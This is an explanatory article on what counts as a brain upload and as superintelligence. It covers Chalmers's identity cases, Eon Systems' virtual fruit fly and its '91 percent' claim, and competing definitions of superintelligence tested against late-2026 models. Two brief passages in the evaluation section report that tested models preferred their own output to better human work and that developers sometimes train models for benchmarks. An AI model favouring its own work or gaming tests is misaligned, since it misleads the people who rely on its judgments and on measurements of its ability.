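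To match the behavior of a skilled worker, an emulation has to cope with surprises and keep learning for years, which a model that reproduces only a few minutes of brain activity could not do. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation at its most faithful would pass a personalized Turing test, in which people who knew the original could not tell which of the two was answering.

People who hope to escape death by uploading need level 6c. Carrico treats this hope as a sign of faith. Michael Andregg, chief executive of the company behind the fruit fly, expressed it in the series of posts announcing the fly. He wrote that a successful upload "should feel like you", have your values, memories and relationships, and be free from illness and death.

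Sandberg and Bostrom describe level 6c in terms of self-concern. If an emulation meets this criterion and will be in pain tomorrow, the person about to be scanned has reason to dread that pain as their own. An emulation that doesn't meet it could still do a dying woman's job perfectly without giving her any reason to expect to live another day.

### The copy and the gradual replacement

Chalmers discusses whether a person would survive uploading in his 2010 paper on the singularity. He begins with a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed. A man named Dave walks out of the laboratory, and a computer starts to run an emulation of his brain. Chalmers calls the two of them BioDave and DigiDave. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation would inherit the original's traits and then develop separately through its own experiences. By evening, then, BioDave and DigiDave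 would have different memories of the afternoon. This case leads to a pessimistic argument about scans that destroy the brain:

1. If BioDave survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when BioDave survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. Destructive uploading therefore does not preserve Dave.

The second premise is plausible because destroying a brain adds nothing to the copy. Someone could reject it by holding that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. Dave would then be BioDave if the brain survives and DigiDave if it does not. But on this theory, whether DigiDave is Dave can depend on what a technician does to a body in another room.

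The philosopher Derek Parfit replied differently to cases like this. He thought that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right kind of connection to a person's memories, character and plans, whether or not they are the same person. Two people could have that connection to Dave even though they cannot both be him. If Parfit is right, Dave might accept the whole argument and still regard a destructive scan as about as good as survival. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion is compatible with this view, since either the same person or "a surviving continuer" would satisfy it.

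Chalmers's other case supports a more optimistic conclusion. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, and his conscious life has continued throughout. The argument is:

1. After each operation, Dave is the same person as he was before it.
2. If every operation preserves Dave, the person at the end is Dave.
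3. Dave therefore survives the complete replacement of his brain.

A critic may compare this with pulling out a man's hairs one at a time, where no single hair makes him bald but he ends up bald. The comparison does not show where the argument goes wrong. If Dave is the same person from January to February and from February to March, he is the same person from January to March. The critic therefore has to reject the first premise for at least one month, or say that in some months there is no definite answer to whether Dave is still the same person. People who believe that a person is a living organism can do that, because they think Dave dies at some point during the 100 months, even if nobody can say in which one.

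If the operations happened once a second, the replacement would take less than two minutes and begin to look like a destructive scan. If speed makes no difference, Dave survives destructive uploading, which contradicts the pessimistic argument. Chalmers leaves the destructive case open but writes that he would be happy to upload himself gradually.

Gradual replacement avoids creating a second Dave to compete with the first, unless the surgeons keep the pieces they remove and later reassemble them into a living brain. In that case, one Dave would have continuous experience and the other would be made of all the original tissue.

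Two people could agree about every neuron in Dave's head and every circuit in the computer and still disagree about whether he had survived the upload. A forecast that people will survive by uploading before 2060 therefore fails the clairvoyance test unless the forecaster specifies a theory of personal identity.

### A chatbot trained on someone's letters

The definitions differ less on chatbots. Zanichelli and colleagues classify a language model trained on a person's diary as a simulation. The model learns statistical patterns in the text, so it can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

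The same reasoning applies to letters. A more capable language model would invent better stories, but it could not recover a memory that left no trace in the writing. The chatbot is not an emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction or Carboncopies' definition, because it does not recreate what happened inside the writer's brain. It also fails levels 3 to 5 of the success criteria.

The chatbot might still reach level 6a. If the dead writer's friends could not tell its messages from the writer's, it would have passed a written form of the personalized Turing test. Someone who defines an upload by how it behaves in conversation would then have to call the chatbot an upload. But it would be hard to believe that the writer had survived, unless all that matters in survival is that someone goes on writing in the same way.

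Chalmers considers a more ambitious possibility, in which a superintelligence reconstructs a person's brain from records of their life. If the reconstruction had the right internal dynamics, it could count as an emulation. Letters alone would not be enough, because a vast number of different brains could have produced the same letters.

### How Eon built its fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly in a sandy arena. The fly follows taste cues toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Points of light beside it represent activity in its brain. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The posts drew millions of views.

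Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) came out two days after Andregg's announcement and describes the work as an integration of existing models. The main parts were:

- a brain model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues had published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections
- a model of the fly's visual motion system by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues
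- NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly

The system runs in a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The activity spreads through the connectome for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain toward the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk faster", "turn" or "groom". Controllers in the body model follow these instructions to move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

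The controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The brain model therefore selects actions and steers, but does not compute how to move six legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modeling the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these descending neurons, while Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each would affect the body. Eon also acknowledges that the visual activity in the demonstration is "somewhat decorative", because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

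### What the 91 percent measured

Andregg's posts and Eon's technical account do not explain where the 91 percent came from. It matches a result that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues reported in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), which describes the brain model before Eon gave it a body. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, 91 percent were correct. Most of the predictions were about which neurons respond to a taste or touch, and which ones start feeding or grooming. If Andregg's figure comes from this result, it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly walks, forages or behaves in general.

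Shiu and colleagues used a very simple artificial neuron called "leaky integrate-and-fire". Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, which gradually leaks back to a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, and the strength of a connection depends on how many synapses the scan shows. The researchers set only one number themselves, the size of a single synapse's effect.

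Many of the 164 predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The researchers then used light to switch on the same cells in live flies.

| Model's prediction | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Would extend | 10 | 1 |
| Would not extend | 4 | 91 |

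The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. This may be why Eon cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross said 95 percent for the 2024 model in his announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. But 92 of the 106 types had no effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. Shiu and colleagues report that without this screen the model's overall accuracy falls from 91 to 84 percent.

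The screen is still impressive. The model found 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false alarm, whereas always answering "no" would have found none. It also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed this. Scientists had thought those neurons attracted flies to salt. The connectome clearly carries information about what the brain does, because sugar activated the main feeding neuron in every simulation with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections at random.

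These results are evidence about flies in general. The connectome came from one female fly, which died before anyone scanned her brain, and the experiments used other flies. Nobody tested whether the model resembled that fly more than any other. Even a score of 100 percent would have been evidence for an emulation of a generic fly brain, not for an upload of an individual fly.

The model also falls short of a generic emulation. Its neurons do not fire unless something activates them, so it has no waking or sleeping activity of its own, which makes even level 3 doubtful. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, whose scales have four steps, from pure simulation at 1 to the most brainlike at 4. The table below shows where the model falls on these scales, according to its published description.

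| Feature | Eon's brain model | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Taken from a complete connectome | 4 |
| Share of neurons | Roughly the whole brain, but not the body | 3 |
| Timing | Fast enough to represent individual spikes | 3 |
| Individual neurons | Single points with no internal structure | 3 |
| Cell types | Excitatory and inhibitory only | 2 |
| Plasticity, or lasting change through experience | None | 1 |
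| Neuromodulation, the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave | None | 1 |

### Objections and the company's own account

Carboncopies argues that the body model makes the brain model look better than it is. The controllers can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a tidy step, so viewers cannot tell how well the brain model is working. The arena may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. Carboncopies calls this a "puppet effect" and concludes that Eon produced a clever integration of earlier work but not an upload.

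According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that he had privately advised Eon not to say, without very good evidence, that it had uploaded a fly. He asked to see the publication that offered such evidence. Hanson, another adviser to the company, reposted the comment. Neither man is hostile to uploading as a goal, and Hayworth says he objected because he takes it seriously.

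Eon had disclosed many of the limitations itself. Andregg's announcement said that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the team could not trace its motor neurons, because the scan did not include the body. The technical account calls the fly a "work-in-progress". It says that the model largely leaves out hunger, learning and hormones, among other things, and that the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter, for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

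By its own description, then, Eon had connected a simplified model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. This was useful engineering, and the demonstration is a fair, if modest, test of whether wiring can select the right action, but it isn't an upload by any of the three definitions. The announcement was also misleading because Andregg went on, within a few posts, from an "uploaded" fly with no long-term memory to an uploaded "you" with all of a person's memories. Readers could easily take the fly as evidence that the second kind of upload was on its way, although the word had changed its meaning.

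### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, a preprint that tests how much realistic behavior reveals about a brain model. They joined a simulated fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons.

Sensors in the fly's legs sent signals to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. The researchers left the worm network unchanged and placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's leg joints. They trained this added network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the recorded movements of real flies. The combined system learned to walk with realistic leg movements and coordination, but Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless.

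If an uploaded fly is any program that makes a fly's body walk like a fly, this program counts, although it contains no part of a fly's brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues had already shown, in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), that a trained network with no connectome, not even a worm's, could make the same simulated body walk and fly. Walking is therefore very weak evidence that a model reproduces a brain.

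The preprint's reviewers at the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but criticized the experiment. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's brain, but they did not test this. One reviewer asked them to run the system with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and some other simple system. Without those controls, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. It might have, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic. Another reviewer therefore doubted that the result was meaningless, and asked how the researchers could have recognized a bad model if they had not built it to be bad.

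The missing controls weaken the claim that the worm's brain was irrelevant, but they matter less for the definition of an upload. A single system that walks like a fly without a fly's brain shows that walking like a fly isn't enough to make something an upload of a fly.

The experiment does not show that the brain model in Eon's fly was useless. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the fly's parts, but Eon's own account describes slightly modified existing walking controllers and connections chosen by hand. In that design, the brain model has to activate the right command neurons before the fly will groom or eat. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model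 was more accurate than a random one. Shuffling the connectome would test this directly. Shiu and colleagues did so for the brain alone in 2024, but Eon has reported no such test of the complete fly.

The distinction became more important in September 2026, when Janelia and Google released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. Unlike Eon's model, it includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the body. Programmers soon had virtual fly brains "playing" *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

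Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several such demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." Most did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement, and in some, a flexible trained program on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the behavior. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it could play only the one track it had trained on.

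### Tests of internal dynamics and memory

Carboncopies wants to score an emulation by how closely its internal activity matches a living brain's, rather than by how well it performs a task. It proposes three questions to ask about a digital fly, none of which has been answered "yes" for Eon's fly.

The first test concerns the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar integrate-and-fire model has accurately reproduced this behavior, so other researchers have met the test for that circuit in isolation. Eon has not reported this result for the complete fly.

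Carboncopies also asks whether the simulated fly's behavior changes with its internal state, as a real fly's does. A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Eon's model largely leaves out hunger, arousal and recent experience, so it cannot currently pass this test.

The third question is whether the model carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. Carboncopies calls a model that doesn't "a generic model, not an upload". Nobody has shown that a model of any animal meets this condition.

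Zanichelli and colleagues propose three related tests for a model: whether it predicts neural activity that wasn't used to fit it, whether it responds as the real brain does when researchers switch particular neurons on or off, and whether it produces the right behavior in a body. Shiu and colleagues' experiments with light are a partial example of the second test. The field now has standard benchmarks for predicting neural activity, but no agreed criteria for judging a whole emulation. Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to fill that gap, and Eon said in March that it was drafting its own framework for describing how faithful an upload is. None of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues rated scored highly on every feature.

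A major obstacle is that few projects record an animal's neural activity while it is alive and then map the same animal's wiring after it dies. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. The closest attempts reached about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in *C. elegans*.

A memory test would not need complete recordings. Researchers could train ten flies to avoid one smell and ten to avoid another, scan all twenty, and give the scans to a team that did not know which flies had learned what. The team would build twenty models and see which smell each one avoided. Guessing would give at least 15 correct answers only about 2 percent of the time. Only the scan would contain information about which smell the fly had learned to avoid, so a well-trained body could not account for a correct answer the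 way it could for walking.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost of mapping a zebrafish brain at roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping twenty fly brains for such a test would cost about $280 million. The worm *C. elegans* can also learn to avoid a smell, and mapping twenty worms would cost about $600,000.

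## What counts as superintelligence

An upload that ran at the speed of the original brain would be no cleverer than the original person. In *FAQ*, a set of answers for newcomers, Bostrom (1998) describes two kinds of superintelligence. "Weak superintelligence" is a humanlike brain that runs much faster, such as an upload at a thousand times normal speed. "Strong superintelligence" is also better in kind. Bostrom writes that a dog's brain would not become equivalent to a human's however fast it ran. He adds that the line between weak and strong may not be clear-cut.

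Several other scholarly definitions of superintelligence are vague about how much smarter than humans a machine must be, and they differ in which humans they compare it with.

### The definitions compared

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used the older name "ultraintelligent machine" for one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. The definition covers both conscious and unconscious intellects, running on anything from a digital computer to cultured brain tissue.

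The main definition in Bostrom's 2014 book is looser: a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). Wilks (2019), in a lecture on the dangers of AI, quotes a second wording from Bostrom, which requires a superintelligence to do far better than "the best current human minds" in many "very general cognitive domains".

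*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the most demanding definition. Under this definition, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must, on virtually all tasks, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

| Definition | Comparator | Range of tasks | Margin | Time and computing power |
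|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, main wording | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, second wording | The best current human minds | Many very general domains | "Greatly outperform" | Not stated |
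| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably outperforms | About ten times faster than the experts, with no limit on computing power |

The definitions differ most in whom the machine is compared with. Good's machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels, a combination of abilities that no real person has. The "humans" in Bostrom's main 2014 wording could be the best people in each field or ordinary adults. A machine that was somewhat better at medical research than any living scientist, but worse than the whole field of medicine, might meet the older definitions in that subject but would fail the 2026 one.

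The definitions also differ in the range of tasks they cover. Taken literally, Good's "all" is impossible to satisfy, because a careful adult already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and so can't be far surpassed at it. "Practically every" and "virtually all" avoid this problem but leave open how many exceptions are allowed. Bostrom's 1998 list helps a little, because it rules out a machine without social skills, even one that excels at proving theorems.

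"Far", "much" and "greatly" have no agreed cutoff. Genewein and colleagues need no such word because the standard they compare the machine with already includes the margin. Theirs is also the only definition with a time limit. Under the others, a machine that took forty years to answer each question could count as superintelligent if its answers were good enough. None of the definitions limits cost, so a machine that used all of a country's electricity could qualify.

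Some writers include self-improvement in the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that authors often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, and propose reserving "ultraintelligence" for an AI that can also improve its own architecture. Good left self-improvement out of his definition and argued for it separately, in his case for an intelligence explosion. Writers who include it cannot use the arrival of ultraintelligence as evidence that machines will improve themselves, because their definition already requires it.

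### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom replaced the weak and strong kinds with three forms. According to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

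The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would finish only a little sooner than one. A group needs work it can divide, and its members lose time communicating.

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, shows how quickly this limits a group. If a fraction s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, N equal workers can speed it up by at most

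1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10 percent of a task must be done in sequence and the rest can be divided up, 10,000 workers would finish about ten times sooner than one worker, even if communication takes no time, whereas a single mind running 10,000 times faster than that worker would finish 10,000 times sooner.

Quality is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows what it would mean for a mind to be ten times better in kind. One possible test is whether an ordinary person could reach the same result with unlimited time. If so, speed alone would be enough. However, this test can't be run in practice.

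Bostrom argues that each form could eventually create the others, so the three have the same "indirect reach" even though their direct abilities differ. A fast mind, for example, could design a better one. The differences still matter to forecasters because one form could arrive decades before another.

### Companies and teams of AI agents

If a collective can be superintelligent, perhaps some already are. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by the economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research, who argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as collective systems. Kuipers (2012) makes the more modest claim that corporations are artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents.

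In 1998, Bostrom ruled out counting companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The example is less convincing for a company, which can appoint a spokesperson, although that person talks without much help from the rest of the organization.

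Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, makes a stronger case against counting companies as superintelligences by separating tasks that divide well among many people from those that don't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than to let its strongest player choose the moves, and would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team that anyone in the world could join by voting on its moves.

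AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to beginners, tests companies against Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Companies lack the speed, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack the quality, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. They come closest to the collective form, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any human group today.

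This last condition excludes every existing company by definition. It also means that the three forms are measured against different standards. A speed superintelligence has to outdo a typical person, while a collective one has to outdo every group that now exists. Bostrom concedes that humanity today might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Stone Age.

The mismatch becomes a practical problem with AI agents, because it isn't obvious whether ten thousand copies of a program are one mind or ten thousand. Good (1962) had already noted that people could count closely linked machines as one or as several, depending on the definition they chose. That definition determines whether the copies should be compared with one person or with the best that human groups can do.

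A real case to consider is the solution OpenAI published in September 2026 to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

On this problem, the agents did better than any person or group had managed, so they were superhuman at it whether one counts them as a single system or as a group. They don't yet qualify as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires such results across many very general domains. Searching for a proof also suits a large team unusually well, since agents can try many approaches at once and a computer can check the result.

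Genewein and colleagues avoid having to decide whether a system is one mind or many, because they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies and require it to outperform large groups of experts. This is a sensible solution, but far fewer systems would meet their definition of "superintelligence" than Good's or Bostrom's.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Two of the report's coauthors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention humans at all. It gives an agent π (the Greek letter pi) the score

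Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ (mu). An environment is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simpler environments count for more. An agent scores well if it does well in many different environments, particularly simple ones.

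Nobody can compute the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which ones. A tester could try an agent in a limited set of environments, but the result would depend on which ones the tester chose.

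The score also depends on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language in which the tester measures program length. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On machine A, the shortest program for the maze is 2 bits long and the shortest for the card game is 5 bits long. On machine B, these lengths are swapped. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent Q earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game.

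| Reference machine | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.075 |
| B | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.206 |

P is three times as intelligent as Q on machine A, but Q is almost four times as intelligent as P on machine B. Theorists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant because any such machine can run another's programs with an interpreter of fixed length, but an interpreter of only 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice.

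The report's use of the score is "not literal". The score serves as a guide, giving general intelligence a meaning as success over an ever wider range of tasks and suggesting that intelligence lies on a continuum. AIXI is at the top. It is a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score, and no computer could run it exactly. ASI and human-level AGI are below it. The report treats them as broad regions of the scale, so it doesn't try to define their exact boundaries.

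The measure supports the idea of a continuum, but it cannot show where humans, research teams or current AI models fall on it. It also ignores how much time and computing power an agent needs. Genewein and colleagues mention that the tasks could be limited to those of current and future human interest, which would make the score more relevant but bring human judgment back into the definition.

### The objection to "human-level"

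Every other definition in this section depends on a comparison with humans, but Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that there is no fixed human standard. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed which tasks to include, how to combine the results or how much time to allow. People are also good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at other tasks, such as long arithmetic, so their intelligence isn't fully general. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the resources allowed.

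He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop meeting a definition of AGI. For example, suppose an AI counts as general if it succeeds at 90 percent of an office's tasks, and it can do everything except graphic design. It passes in an office where design is 9 percent of the tasks and fails in one where design is 11 percent.

But in the same example, the AI's success rate fell only from 91 to 89 percent, so anyone who described it as "good at most office work" would have been right about both offices. Genewein and colleagues defend coarse terms on similar grounds. They need AGI and ASI to be clearly different, and the exact boundaries don't matter for that. Arbital likewise warns against the continuum fallacy, the mistake of concluding that two things are alike because a series of small steps connects them. Small steps could lead from a pocket calculator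 to a machine that outperformed every research field in the world, but clearly only the latter would be a superintelligence.

Majumdar's argument is a convincing objection to forecasting a date for "human-level AI", because a machine will reach human level at different times for different tasks. It is a much weaker objection to discussing what might follow if machines became far more capable than people.

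The human standard also changes, because people with better tools can do more. They could even match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. This is why Genewein and colleagues give their imaginary experts the technology of 2010. Fixing the date keeps the standard constant but makes the comparison impossible to carry out. The definition fails the clairvoyance test, because even a clairvoyant could not see what 20,000 experts would have achieved in a hypothetical decade.

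The report briefly considers another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. This would be easier to test, because researchers could run the system both ways and compare the results. Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside because it may put the bar much higher, and because readers might conclude that people had become useless, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

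### AI systems in late 2026

The definitions were easier to apply when every AI system was plainly below human level in most fields. By late 2026, general-purpose models were far above it in some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work by AI that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, many with computer-checked proofs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

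Epoch AI tested models on ordinary work. Last February, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his job to AI, which failed every task. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

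The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the result on that task depended on whether the models were compared with employees or contractors. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

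The tasks come from one research organization, so they are a small sample of what people do. They are still good evidence that these models did not meet the stricter definitions, which require a machine to be much better than the best people, because the models were not yet as good as competent employees. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may be weak in a few fields, so poor graphic design alone would not disqualify it. But original ideas and sound judgment matter in almost every field, and they are close to the "scientific creativity" and "general wisdom" on his 1998 list.

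| Definition | Are the best models of late 2026 superintelligent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | People still do some intellectual work better |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | The models are weak in originality and judgment |
| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" means the best people | No | The same |
| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" means typical adults | Undecided | Typical adults might not meet Epoch AI's standard either |
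| Bostrom, 2014, second wording | Undecided | It is unclear whether mathematics and programming are "very general", or how many domains are "many" |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No | The models would have to beat whole research fields at nearly everything |
| Legg-Hutter measure | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no threshold |
| Far better than people in at least one domain | Yes | Mathematics, and chess since long before |

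The last row is based on what Bostrom calls "domain-specific" superintelligence. Erler and Müller's examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which play board games far better than any person and cannot do anything else. A model that solves famous problems in mathematics and writes mediocre research articles doesn't fit that category, because it can also work outside its best domain. It doesn't fit the general category either, because it isn't far better than people at most things.

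The 2026 definition is hard to apply even to a single task such as the Navier–Stokes proof. If the imaginary experts would have needed the full ten years, the agents easily met the requirement to be ten times faster, because they took 88 hours, about a thousandth of that time. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for much longer than ten years, but tens of thousands of them had never worked on it together, so nobody can say whether such a group would have succeeded.

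### Why uneven ability strains a single threshold

A single threshold works well when abilities rise together, but otherwise whether a machine counts as superintelligent depends on how one combines them. Suppose researchers could score machines in ten fields on a scale where the best human gets 100. One machine scores 300 in five fields and 80 in the other five, while a second scores 120 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 190 against 120, but it beats the best human in only five fields, while the second does so in all ten. If "much smarter" means a score of at least 150, neither machine qualifies in every field.

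Real models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they do actual work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch AI's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can give a misleading picture of work because they tend to include tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

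The best way to combine abilities depends on what the definition is for. If a research project has five steps and a machine succeeds at four of them 99 percent of the time and at the fifth 50 percent of the time, it will complete the project about 48 percent of the time. Making it perfect at the first four would raise that only to 50 percent. The weakest necessary skill therefore matters most for a forecast about machines replacing researchers. A forecast about a particular danger, such as attacks on computer systems, may depend on one strong skill, which a machine could have without meeting any general definition of superintelligence.

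Uneven progress also makes the milestones harder to order. Many forecasts assume that AI will reach human level before it becomes superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to qualify. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. If its remaining weaknesses then disappeared quickly, it could become one of the older kinds of superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

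## Superintelligence in company plans, bills and politics

For decades, the people who wrote about superintelligence were mostly philosophers, computer scientists and novelists. In 2025, large technology companies began to name it as a goal. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed to ban it, and the US president ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "superintelligence". Few of these uses match any of the older definitions.

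### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". He didn't explain how much smarter than people such a system would be. The assistant he described would know its users well, help them pursue their goals and be better friends, and run on devices such as glasses that can see and hear what they do. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry wanted instead to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work.

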